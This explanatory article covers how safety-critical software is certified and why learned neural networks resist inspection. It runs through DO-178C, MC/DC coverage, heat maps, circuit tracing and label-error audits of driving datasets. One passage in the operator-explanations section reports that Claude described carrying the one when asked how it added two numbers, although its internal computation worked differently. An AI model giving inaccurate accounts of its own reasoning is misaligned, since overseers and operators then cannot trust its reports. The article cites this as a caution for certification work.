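# Verifying safety-critical software learned from data that no engineer can inspect

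## How are machines and hand-written programs shown to be safe?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Aircraft, cars and medical devices all contain such systems, and their makers have to give good grounds for trusting them before anyone depends on them. Engineers use "assurance" to mean the planned work and evidence that support this trust. In regulated industries, an authority then examines the evidence and decides on certification, which is a formal finding that the product meets the safety rules that apply to it.

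Engineers first developed safety assurance methods for metal parts, and later for programs they write line by line. Many newer systems also contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. People who want to approve these components nearly always start from the older methods, so it helps to know what those methods rely on.

### Inspecting a metal part

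The designer of a fitting that joins a wing to a fuselage, for example, issues a drawing that specifies the shape, the permitted deviation in each dimension, the alloy and the heat treatment. The mill that supplies the metal certifies the composition and measured strength of the batch. An inspector measures the finished part against the drawing. Technicians then search it for flaws using non-destructive testing, which leaves the part unharmed. They may use a dye that seeps into surface cracks, ultrasound that reflects off hidden voids, or electric currents in the metal that change path around a crack. Some parts, such as pressure vessels and lifting gear, also undergo a direct test of strength. They must hold a proof load, applied once and greater than any load expected in service, without deforming permanently.

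A safety factor covers much of the remaining uncertainty. An airliner's structure must not break under 1.5 times the highest load engineers expect in service.

Static strength is easier to verify than resistance to fatigue, in which repeated loads far below the breaking load start small cracks in metal and make them grow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks manufacturers to assume that this will happen. Under the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), a cracked structure should still carry reasonable loads until somebody finds the crack. Engineers first identify the elements whose loss could bring down the aircraft. They estimate the loads from measured histories of gusts, manoeuvres, landings and cabin pressurisation. They then use analysis, backed by tests on cracked specimens, to work out how long a crack takes to grow from the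 smallest size an inspection can detect to the critical size, at which the remaining metal can no longer carry the required load.

Suppose this growth takes 12,000 flights and the airline inspects every 4,000. Three inspections fall inside the window no matter when the crack starts, although in the worst case the third comes just before the crack turns critical. If each inspection had a 90% chance of finding the crack, and the three were independent, all three would miss it once in a thousand cases. In practice they are not fully independent, because a spot that is hard to inspect once is hard to inspect every time, but a crack also gets easier to see as it grows. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a handbook tied to crack-growth software that began in the US Air Force, describes a military practice based on the same logic, which requires the structure to survive a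 period of use longer than the planned inspection interval.

The window for finding a crack depends heavily on the inspection method. Under the assumptions in the handbook's tables, ultrasound, eddy currents and similar methods may miss a quarter-inch corner crack at a hole in thick metal, and a visual check of an assembled aircraft may miss a two-inch crack. AFGROW takes the two-inch figure from inspections of large transport aircraft during fatigue tests. The FAA (1998) based the date of the first inspection on the time a crack would take to grow from a manufacturing defect missed by the factory's own checks.

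Inspection has limits even for metal. In an ageing aircraft, many tiny cracks can form along a row of rivets and together weaken the whole panel. At first, each crack is too small for normal methods to find reliably. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to test a full-scale structure and set a limit on the aircraft's operating life, rather than rely on inspection alone. Until the test is finished, no aircraft of the type may fly more than half as many cycles as the test structure has completed.

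All of this depends on a favour from physics. Nobody tests a fitting at every possible load. Engineers test at some loads and infer the rest, and they may do so because metal responds smoothly. A standard approximation for crack growth, Paris's law, reads

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

where a is the crack's length, N the number of load cycles, and ΔK the swing in stress intensity at the crack's tip during a cycle. C and m are constants that laboratories measure for each alloy. With m at about 3, a typical value for metals, 10% more stress makes the crack grow about a third faster. It does not make it grow a thousand times faster. Tests at 100 and 120 kilonewtons therefore say a good deal about 110. There are exceptions, such as buckling and resonance, where a small change in conditions has a large effect, but the same physics tells engineers where to look for them.

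### Why software needs other evidence

A program does not wear out. Its instructions are the same on the millionth run as on the first, and every copy is identical. When a program fails on working hardware, the cause is a design fault, meaning a mistake in the requirements, design or code that was present from the start and that particular inputs exposed. Installing a spare therefore helps less with programs than with pumps. A second computer protects against a broken chip, but if it runs the same program on the same inputs, it will produce the same error at the same moment.

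A program also doesn't have to respond smoothly to changes in its input. It can be right at 999 and 1,001 but wrong at 1,000. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) describes a real error in the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small science satellite. A slip of a few characters set a threshold to 1.7453 radians per second instead of 0.0017453, making it a thousand times too high. No measurement of the satellite's hardware would have revealed the error.

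Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) say in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide from NASA, the FAA and industry, that the usual statistical approaches to quality work well for physical devices but do not apply to software. Testing every input would show whether the software is safe, and this may be feasible for a very simple device. The FAA accepts that it is not feasible for complex systems and asks for control over how people develop the software, with stricter control where a failure could do more harm.

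### Failure targets and assurance levels

Under the FAA's guidance for airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), engineers sort every failure condition into one of five classes by its effect. Each class has a target for the average probability of failure per flight hour. The class also determines the design assurance level (DAL) of software that could cause the failure.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | DAL | Code coverage that tests must reach |
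|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less | B | Statements and decisions |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C | Statements |
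| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D | None |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | None |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. According to the FAA, the figure dates from the 1960s, when the British authorities certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, which left one per ten million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours.

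For hardware, engineers can work towards such a number by combining measured failure rates. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion, provided that nothing can disable both at once. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as sufficient evidence. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, except in narrow cases, such as a failure so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen.

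Nobody calculates a failure rate for a program in this way. Instead, the severity of a failure sets the level, and the level sets how much work the developers must do and document. The claim that level A work produces software good enough for a one-in-a-billion target is a judgement based on experience with earlier aircraft.

### From requirement to tested code

The work itself follows DO-178C, published by RTCA, a US standards body for aviation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982. The current version, from 2011, is mostly an update of DO-178B, which was a full rewrite in 1992. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software. DO-178C sets no objectives for software at level E.

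Suppose an aircraft needs a warning that sounds whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, or when a pilot presses a test button. Engineers turn this into high-level software requirements, then derive low-level requirements that are detailed enough to code from. These specify which signal to read, how often to read it, and what to do when the altimeter gives no reading. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that the aircraft's computer runs.

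At each step from requirements to code, engineers record which item comes from which. They call this traceability, and the links must work in both directions. An auditor can follow them down to check that nothing in the original requirement has been lost, and should be able to follow them up from any line of code to the reason it exists. Code without a reason is suspect. Reviewers also compare each level with the one above it, and at the higher assurance levels many of these checks need a reviewer other than the author. They check the quality of the requirements too, such as whether each is specific enough to test. For example, a requirement should say that a warning must sound "within half a second" rather than "promptly", which a tester can't measure.

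Testing also starts from the requirements. Some tests use normal inputs, and others use abnormal ones to check whether the software handles them. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that testers should not derive their tests from the code. A tester who relies on the code to learn what it should do will tend to accept whatever it does, and cannot discover a requirement that the programmer forgot.

Requirements-based tests exercise only the functions somebody asked for, and the code may contain others. Testers therefore also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code and logic the tests have exercised. If the tests never run a stretch of code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose and should be removed.

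### The MC/DC test

Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. For level A software, the tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

The landing-gear warning has the form "(A and B) or C", where A is "gear up", B is "below 500 feet" and C is "test button pressed". Each condition can be true or false, which makes eight combinations, and testing four of them is enough for MC/DC.

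| Test | A: gear up | B: below 500 ft | C: button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | sounds |
| 2 | false | true | false | silent |
| 3 | true | false | false | silent |
| 4 | true | false | true | sounds |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, and the outcome changes with it. The same is true of B between tests 1 and 3, and of C between tests 3 and 4. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", test 2 would set off the warning and reveal the mistake. If the programmer had left out the button, test 4 would not set off the warning.

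The four tests can still miss a fault. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", so that the button works only with the gear up. All four tests would still give the expected result. Replacing the fourth test with one where the gear is down, the aircraft is below 500 feet and the button is pressed would also give a valid MC/DC set, and would catch the error. A tester working from a good requirement ("the button shall sound the warning at any time") should try the button with the gear down, which is one reason coverage supplements requirements-based testing rather than replacing it.

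MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2^n. With three conditions, that is a minimum of four tests instead of eight, but the saving grows quickly with more conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of some 20,000 logical expressions in the level A software of five airborne units. About four in five had a single condition, and two had 36 or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while running every combination at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years.

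Critics in the industry have called MC/DC expensive and unrelated to safety, and companies rarely publish the data that would settle the argument. The HETE-2 study is one of the few public checks. Dupuy and Leveson first tested the satellite's roughly 6,000 lines of control code against its specification, then added the tests that MC/DC called for. Finding the gaps and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time and turned up errors that the first round had missed. One error arose because the programmers had changed the record of the solar paddles from a single bit to four, one for each paddle, but several places in the code still used the old format. The software therefore chose the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia once the paddles were out, though the effect was too small to notice in simulation. This was a single program, and an easy one for MC/DC, because only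 11% of its decisions combined several conditions. Still, the study shows that a measure with no direct link to safety requirements can help testers find important faults.

As of 2015, according to Rushby, no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements. Compliance with DO-178C gives strong evidence that a program meets its requirements. A separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft examines whether those requirements are right, and Holloway and Graydon observe that the entire argument depends on that assessment. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 were failures of requirements. A flight-control function pushed the nose down in response to readings from one faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified.

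### From written rules to learned weights

Showing that a hand-written program is safe therefore depends on someone having written down what the program should do. Engineers turn to machine learning largely where nobody knows how to write that down. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe the move to machine learning as a reversal, because programmers used to write the rules that govern a system's behaviour and now an algorithm derives them from data.

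Learning from data usually produces a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a fixed offset, and passes on the total. In a common design, it passes on zero if the total is negative. For example, a unit with inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 0.8 and −0.3, and an offset of 0.1 gets a total of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so it outputs zero. If the second weight were −0.1, it would output 0.3. A network that detects pedestrians takes in the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, passes these numbers through dozens of such layers, and outputs a score for "pedestrian". It may have many millions of weights, which together with the connections between units determine every output.

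A training program sets the network's weights. In supervised learning, engineers collect training data in which each example comes with the right answer, such as street images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The weights start at more or less random values. The program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. The engineers choose the examples, the layout of the network and settings such as the size of each change.

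In reinforcement learning, a controller learns without being given the correct answers. It tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward that depends on what follows. A controller for merging into traffic might gain points for completing a merge and lose points for making another car brake hard. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that lead to higher rewards become more likely. With either method, developers can freeze the weights before the system enters service so that the network no longer changes with experience.

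Engineers estimate how well a network generalises, meaning how well it does on inputs that were not in its training data, by holding back some examples as test data. If it gets 9,900 of 10,000 unseen images right, its estimated accuracy on images of that kind is 99%, but engineers still have no description of the inputs on which it fails. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the NASA researcher Goodloe attributes this problem to the lack of a specification. The landing-gear requirement gives the right output for any combination of height, gear and button. Engineers have no comparable statement of what makes a set of pixels a hummingbird, only many gigabytes of hummingbird pictures. Traceability therefore fails because there is no such requirement to trace the code to. MC/DC doesn't help either, because a network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with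 hardly any decisions to cover.

Engineers can write down what some learned components should do and check their outputs, because they knew how to build such systems before anyone trained a network to do the job. Collision avoidance for aircraft is one example, and Goodloe would start with applications like it. Perception, the task for which designers most want machine learning, is harder to specify and check.

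*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) treats the data as the specification and points out that it will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Engineers make the same assumption about the wing fitting, where the physics of metal supports it. The assumption has much weaker support for a network. Image classifiers, for example, can change their answer when a picture is altered too slightly for a person to notice.

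Developers can narrow the range of inputs by stating the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). A driver-assistance system's ODD might be freeways in daytime and good weather. Engineers use the ODD to decide what the training and test data have to cover, much as structural engineers use the expected pattern of flights to decide which loads to apply. Errors become more frequent when conditions in use differ from those in the data, which is called distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

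Somebody or something also has to detect when the system leaves its ODD. Satellite positioning can show whether a car is on a freeway, but recognising fog probably takes a camera and another learned component, which will also make errors. Even in clear weather on a permitted road, the car will eventually meet a kind of vehicle that did not exist when its makers collected the training data.

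## What can an engineer learn by looking inside a trained model?

The owners of a trained network can print out every weight, and if they freeze the network after training, the printout stays correct for as long as the system is in service. But the printout is hard for a reviewer to use. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) write in the *AFE 87 Final Report* that engineers can extract the weights and connections, but that this information does not describe the intended behaviour. AFE 87 was a joint project of aircraft and avionics makers, including Airbus, Boeing and Honeywell, and FAA and NASA staff also took part.

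### Why a reviewer cannot read the weights

Aircraft software has always contained tables of numbers, such as runway coordinates and sensor calibrations. A reviewer can check each entry because it represents a specific quantity. For example, the faulty threshold in the HETE-2 satellite was about 100 degrees per second, and anyone who knew the designers wanted a tenth of a degree could see the mistake.

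A single weight in a trained network has no fixed meaning, because two networks can differ in nearly every weight and still compute the same function. Suppose a unit in the middle of a network adds up its weighted inputs and an offset, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If an engineer doubles the offset and all the incoming weights, the unit's output doubles. If the engineer then halves the weights that carry this output to the next layer, the network behaves exactly as it did before. A weight of 0.8 could therefore just as well be 1.6. The order of the units in a layer is also arbitrary. An engineer could shuffle a layer of 100 units into about 10^158 different orders, moving each unit's connections with it, without changing the network's outputs.

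Traceability between requirements and weights fails in both directions. Nobody can point to the weights that fulfil the requirement "detect a pedestrian at 50 metres". Nor can anyone trace a weight back to a requirement, since training sets every weight only to reduce the error on the training examples.

The lack of a trace matters most when a component does something nobody asked for. In a hand-written program, engineers can find the code responsible and remove it. Suppose a runway detector sometimes reports a runway when the camera sees a straight motorway at dusk. The network has no block of code for motorways, and the weights behind the error probably also help it find real runways. An engineer who sets some of those weights to zero will therefore change other outputs too, and will need more tests to find out which. Engineers usually add pictures of motorways to the training data and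 retrain the network instead, but that can change every weight, which leaves them with a new component to verify.

### Full coverage from one test

Structural coverage exists to catch code that the tests have missed. The following lines compute one layer of a network:

```
for i in range(units):
    total = offset[i]
    for j in range(inputs):
        total = total + weight[i][j] * x[j]
    if total < 0:
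        total = 0
    output[i] = total
```

Suppose the layer has two units and receives the inputs 0.5 and 2. The first unit, from the earlier example, has a total of −0.1, which the program replaces with zero. The second has weights 0.5 and 0.4 and no offset, so its total is 1.05, which the program keeps. This one test runs every statement and makes the only "if" come out both true and false. Because that decision has a single condition, the test also satisfies MC/DC.

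If the second unit's first weight changes from 0.5 to 5, its output jumps from 1.05 to 3.3, but coverage is still 100% because the program hasn't changed. A real network runs the same few lines for thousands of units, so almost any image gives full coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, also conclude in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. Coverage still shows that no part of the program went untested, as its designers intended, but the behaviour that could kill someone comes from the table of weights the program multiplies by.

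Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting units instead of statements. In one version, a unit counts as covered once a test pushes its output above a chosen threshold. Redman and colleagues reviewed several such proposals and found that each defined its own criterion, with too little to connect it to established measures such as decision coverage. They also objected to a study that used code coverage of the software running the network as its measure. They compared this to judging an operating system by how thoroughly the hypervisor, the layer beneath that lets several operating systems share a machine, had been tested.

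Counting the units that tests activate gets closer to the network's behaviour, but a tester can't do much with the result. When tests miss a statement in a hand-written program, the tester can ask which requirement calls for it. Individual units have no such requirement. Covering units one at a time also leaves out their combinations. Even a small network with 300 units has about 10^90 conceivable patterns of active and inactive units, many of which no input will produce.

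### The industry's own gap analysis

Redman and colleagues explain that the evidence for conventional aviation software supports both the claim that the program meets its requirements and the claim that it does nothing else. Requirements-based tests mainly support the first claim, while traceability and coverage support the second. A learned component weakens the first because nobody can fully specify a task such as recognising a pedestrian, and the second because existing methods cannot show that a network has no unintended functions.

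The problem also affects the design of the whole aircraft. Engineers run the same program on several computers to guard against hardware failures, and they rely on the development process to keep design errors out. If they can no longer assume that the program is correct, they have to reconsider this arrangement. Redman and colleagues conclude that the current standards are still necessary, because the code that does the multiplication must meet them like any other code, but not sufficient.

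An FAA initiative called the Overarching Properties would require less, replacing many detailed objectives with three broad ones. One of these, "innocuity", requires that any part of a product not needed for its intended behaviour have no unacceptable effect on safety. This suits a network better than a rule that every line of code must have a reason, because nobody has to account for each weight. But someone still has to show that the unneeded behaviour is harmless, which Redman and colleagues think is as hard as before.

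A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, published its own review as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known in the industry as AIR6988 or ER-022. SAE International describes it as a gap analysis of why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI. In its later slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee contrasted learned models with conventional software, which people design for others to read and audit and whose source code traces to functional requirements. People cannot directly understand the design of a learned model or directly trace its details to what the aircraft needs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee also worried about gaps in training data and about how a learned component's uncertain outputs would affect the conventional systems that receive them.

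The two reviews agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because members of the AFE 87 project helped to promote the committee. Bezzecchi and colleagues report stronger evidence, which is that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have endorsed the concerns. Hardly anyone in the industry now argues that the old inspection methods apply to learned software.

### What heat maps show

Interpretability research tries to restore some form of inspection by explaining a network's behaviour in terms people can understand. Some methods try to explain the whole model, and others a single output. The National Academies expect such methods to become more important for learned components because code analysis and requirements tracing may not be enough.

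The best-known tool for image networks is the heat map, or saliency map. In the simplest kind, a program calculates how much the score for "runway" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels that matter most. This can expose a network that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. If most bears in the test images also stood in snow, the system would score well, but a heat map that highlighted the background instead of the animal should make an engineer suspicious. Redman and colleagues tell a similar story, which the page they cite calls an urban legend, about a military network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of enemy tanks from friendly ones.

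A heat map is only useful if it reflects what the network has learned, and in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed that some do not. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output end, redrawing the maps at each step. A map that explains the network's decision should change completely as the learned weights are replaced. The simple kind described above did change. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation barely did, and still showed a crisp outline of the object after randomisation had made the classification meaningless. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training. An engineer shown such a map would have wrongly taken it as evidence that the network was attending to the right object.

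Before they trust a method, engineers can now check whether its map of important pixels depends on the network's weights, but this is a minimal requirement. Even a faithful map shows only where the important pixels are, so the engineer must still guess how the network interpreted them. Redman and colleagues call most of these methods heuristic. Developers can use them to test a hunch about a model, but cannot extract firm rules from them.

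Another option is to copy the network into a form that people can read, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Redman and colleagues suggest trying this, but warn that the copy may perform worse than the original. If the tree agrees with the network on 97% of inputs, reading the tree doesn't show what the network does on the other 3%, which may be the dangerous ones. The inspection is complete only if the aircraft runs the tree instead of the network, which means accepting any loss in performance.

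### Features and circuits

More recent work looks at what happens between input and output. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to re-express the activity of the first as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many features match something a person can name, such as a place or a grammatical role. Researchers then work out which features affect which others, and call the resulting chain a circuit.

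Much of this research concerns language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation is much stronger than a heat map because the researchers predicted the effect of a change inside the model and then observed it.

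The same group reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found that their readable substitute for a small research model chose the same next word as the model about half the time. To study a given prompt, they add correction terms that make the substitute match the model, but these corrections are unexplained. Nobody has measured the share of a model's total behaviour that researchers understand. These two figures don't measure it, and the prompts were mostly short ones that the researchers had picked.

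Level A requires 100% structural coverage, with a justification for anything left over, so a quarter falls far short. Even a higher figure would leave a problem, because a circuit explains only what happened on particular inputs. If engineers find a circuit that makes the model classify motorways as runways, they can act on it. If they find none, the fault may still lie in the part of the model they can't yet read, or appear only on inputs they did not try. The methods are weakest at showing that something is absent, which certification depends on heavily.

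Missing abilities are also hard to find by looking inside a model. The National Academies point out that a network learns to represent only the aspects of its inputs that the training task requires. A reviewer could examine every feature of a pedestrian detector and miss that none responds to a person on an electric scooter, unless the reviewer thought to check for it.

Some researchers would rather build networks that are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, which left each unit with few connections and produced much simpler circuits. The models were less capable as a result, and were hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The network in a small aircraft component might fit within that limit, although this work too was on language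 models.

### Explanations for developers and for operators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two audiences for explanations of a model, one of which is engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to know how the model works and have weeks to find out. In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects explanations for this group to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, and to help find leftover bias and unintended behaviour. It mentions heat maps and pictures of what a network's filters respond to, but only as examples of possible methods.

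Explanations do not replace other evidence in this scheme. EASA requires learning assurance, its term for controlled work on the data, training and resulting model, before explanation, which it considers impractical otherwise. It also admits that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects further safety measures to deal with the remaining risk when full insight is not possible. Redman and colleagues took a similar view in 2020, recommending interpretability methods for development and debugging but doubting that these would be sufficient evidence for certification.

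Operators, the second audience, may have only seconds to use an explanation. For a pilot on final approach, the message "Runway not confirmed", ideally with the system's level of confidence, is more helpful than a map of influential pixels. EASA's stated aim, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, is for operators to understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely. Developers are already building products around this idea. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify what is uncertain. Kairós says that the crew can trace the system's reasoning and that the pilot still decides.

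An explanation can satisfy an operator without being true. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and found one path in the model that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When Claude was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard school method of carrying the one. Trust can also recover for reasons unrelated to safety. Redman and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a robot less after it made navigation errors while guiding them to emergency exits. A well-timed explanation or apology repaired that trust, though neither would have improved the robot's navigation.

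Explanations for operators help only when an operator is there to use them. A draft that EASA (2026) released for comment extends its guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent. For such systems, developers and certifiers have to gain any understanding of the system before the flight.

### Does anyone need to understand the inside?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI to meet the same standards as every other aircraft system, and it wants people to be able to examine, after a failure, how the system works.

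Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, told an industry panel that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice", as Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future*. Ford thinks pilots care whether a function works and whether it alerts them when it fails. He also stresses that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. This lets engineers reproduce a fault, but it doesn't show them how the network will respond to an input that differs slightly from any they have tried.

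Ford can cite a practical success. The FAA has accepted a way to certify a small Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and process, and test results. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which can supply correct answers for comparison. It only gives advice, and it is at level D, for which DO-178C requires no structural coverage. The case shows that the FAA will accept a network that nobody can read when little depends on it and its answers are easy to check.

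Both sides say they want to hold learned components to existing standards, but those standards require scrutiny of the implementation, and more of it as the stakes rise. This is because tests cannot cover every input, and reading the code gives some protection against what tests miss. Judging a component by behaviour alone is reasonable where other evidence can provide that protection. Neither inspection nor testing can yet provide it for a perception network at level A, and the pilots' position amounts to keeping such networks out of level A functions for now.

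The FAA leans towards judging a model by its behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the agency expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. An applicant could meet the requirements for all six without explaining any of the model's weights. The characteristics are how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

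## Why can the training data not be inspected, and what would inspection show?

To show how completely the data cover the valid inputs, the last item on the FAA's list, someone has to know what the data contain. Three obstacles make the data hard to review, though reviewing them seems the natural replacement for reading code because they stand in for a written specification. There is too much data to look at, much of it belongs to other companies, and a reviewer who looks at an example cannot tell how it will affect the network.

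### The size of the job

If a pedestrian detector learned from ten million images and a reviewer spent five seconds on each, the review would take about 14,000 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work. Fifty reviewers could finish in about seven weeks, so inspecting every image is possible but takes a lot of labor.

But five seconds isn't long enough to check that every person on a crowded street has a box in the right place. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) measured how long careful checking takes on KITTI, a well-known set of street images. Annotators gave about 48 answers per box on whether it contained a pedestrian. This took about 125 seconds per box, on top of the time spent drawing it. At that rate, checking ten million images with five objects in each would take 1.7 million hours, or more than 900 working years.

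Developers inspect only part of their training data. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice at a large centre for self-driving cars, where an outside vendor labels the recordings and the centre's own experts audit the labels. Because auditing every data point would cost too much, the researchers built Fixy, a tool that ranks the labels most likely to be wrong so that auditors can start with those.

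### Data in other hands

Many developers start with a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large general collection of data. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own task. They can inspect the smaller set, but they may be unable to inspect the earlier data, either because it is a trade secret or because the original developer did not keep a full record of it.

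Even open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually come without the intermediate versions from training. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for tracing a model's behaviour to its data, notes that the makers of Llama and Qwen released only the final weights.

A carmaker may buy a camera with the detector already installed, from a supplier that won't share its training footage because it regards the footage as its main advantage over competitors. The footage also shows faces and number plates, so privacy law may limit who can see it. An aircraft maker can check a mill's certificate by testing a piece cut from the batch of metal, but a carmaker generally cannot check a supplier's description of the training data by recovering the data from the weights.

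### What audits have found

Audits of public datasets give the best idea of what a review of private data would find. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged examples where a trained model's prediction cast doubt on the label. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where only a random sample was reviewed. About half of the flagged labels were wrong.

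From this, the researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels in each set were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. In the validation set of ImageNet, for years the standard test for image classifiers, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. These figures are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

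A developer cannot show an error rate of one in a thousand on a test set where three labels in a hundred are wrong. Label errors can also make a worse network score higher than a better one. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often.

Driving data have similar faults, even when professionals label them. Kang and colleagues found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They also searched one 15-second scene from their own centre exhaustively and found 24 objects that the vendor had missed. Their tool, Fixy, caught 18 of them. In another case, Fixy found a motorcycle close to the car. Both the vendor and the centre's first audit had missed it, probably because it was visible only briefly.

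The newest of these audits is also the largest for street scenes. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had annotators search KITTI for every visible object and add missing labels to Cityscapes, another set of street images. At least 11 people then judged what each new box contained.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the original labels | 39,597 | 62,649 |
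| Objects after relabelling | 63,348 | 65,856 |
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects still missing after relabelling | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Clear objects at least 40 pixels high without a box, relative to the number of original labels | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The 41.5% for KITTI overstates the original annotators' carelessness, because they deliberately marked some areas of the images as "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled. Many of the other missing objects were small or partly hidden. The last row is a better guide to plain mistakes, and for KITTI it still shows 961 objects in 7,481 images. The fourth row is more discouraging about the prospect of inspecting data completely, because a careful search by many people still left gaps.

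When a pedestrian has no box in the labels, training adjusts the program's weights to treat that pedestrian as background, and testing counts a correct detection as a false alarm. Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 against those labels, but about 27 against the new ones. Part of the drop occurred because the labelling rules also changed, which is a reason to ask a supplier for its labelling rules along with its test scores.

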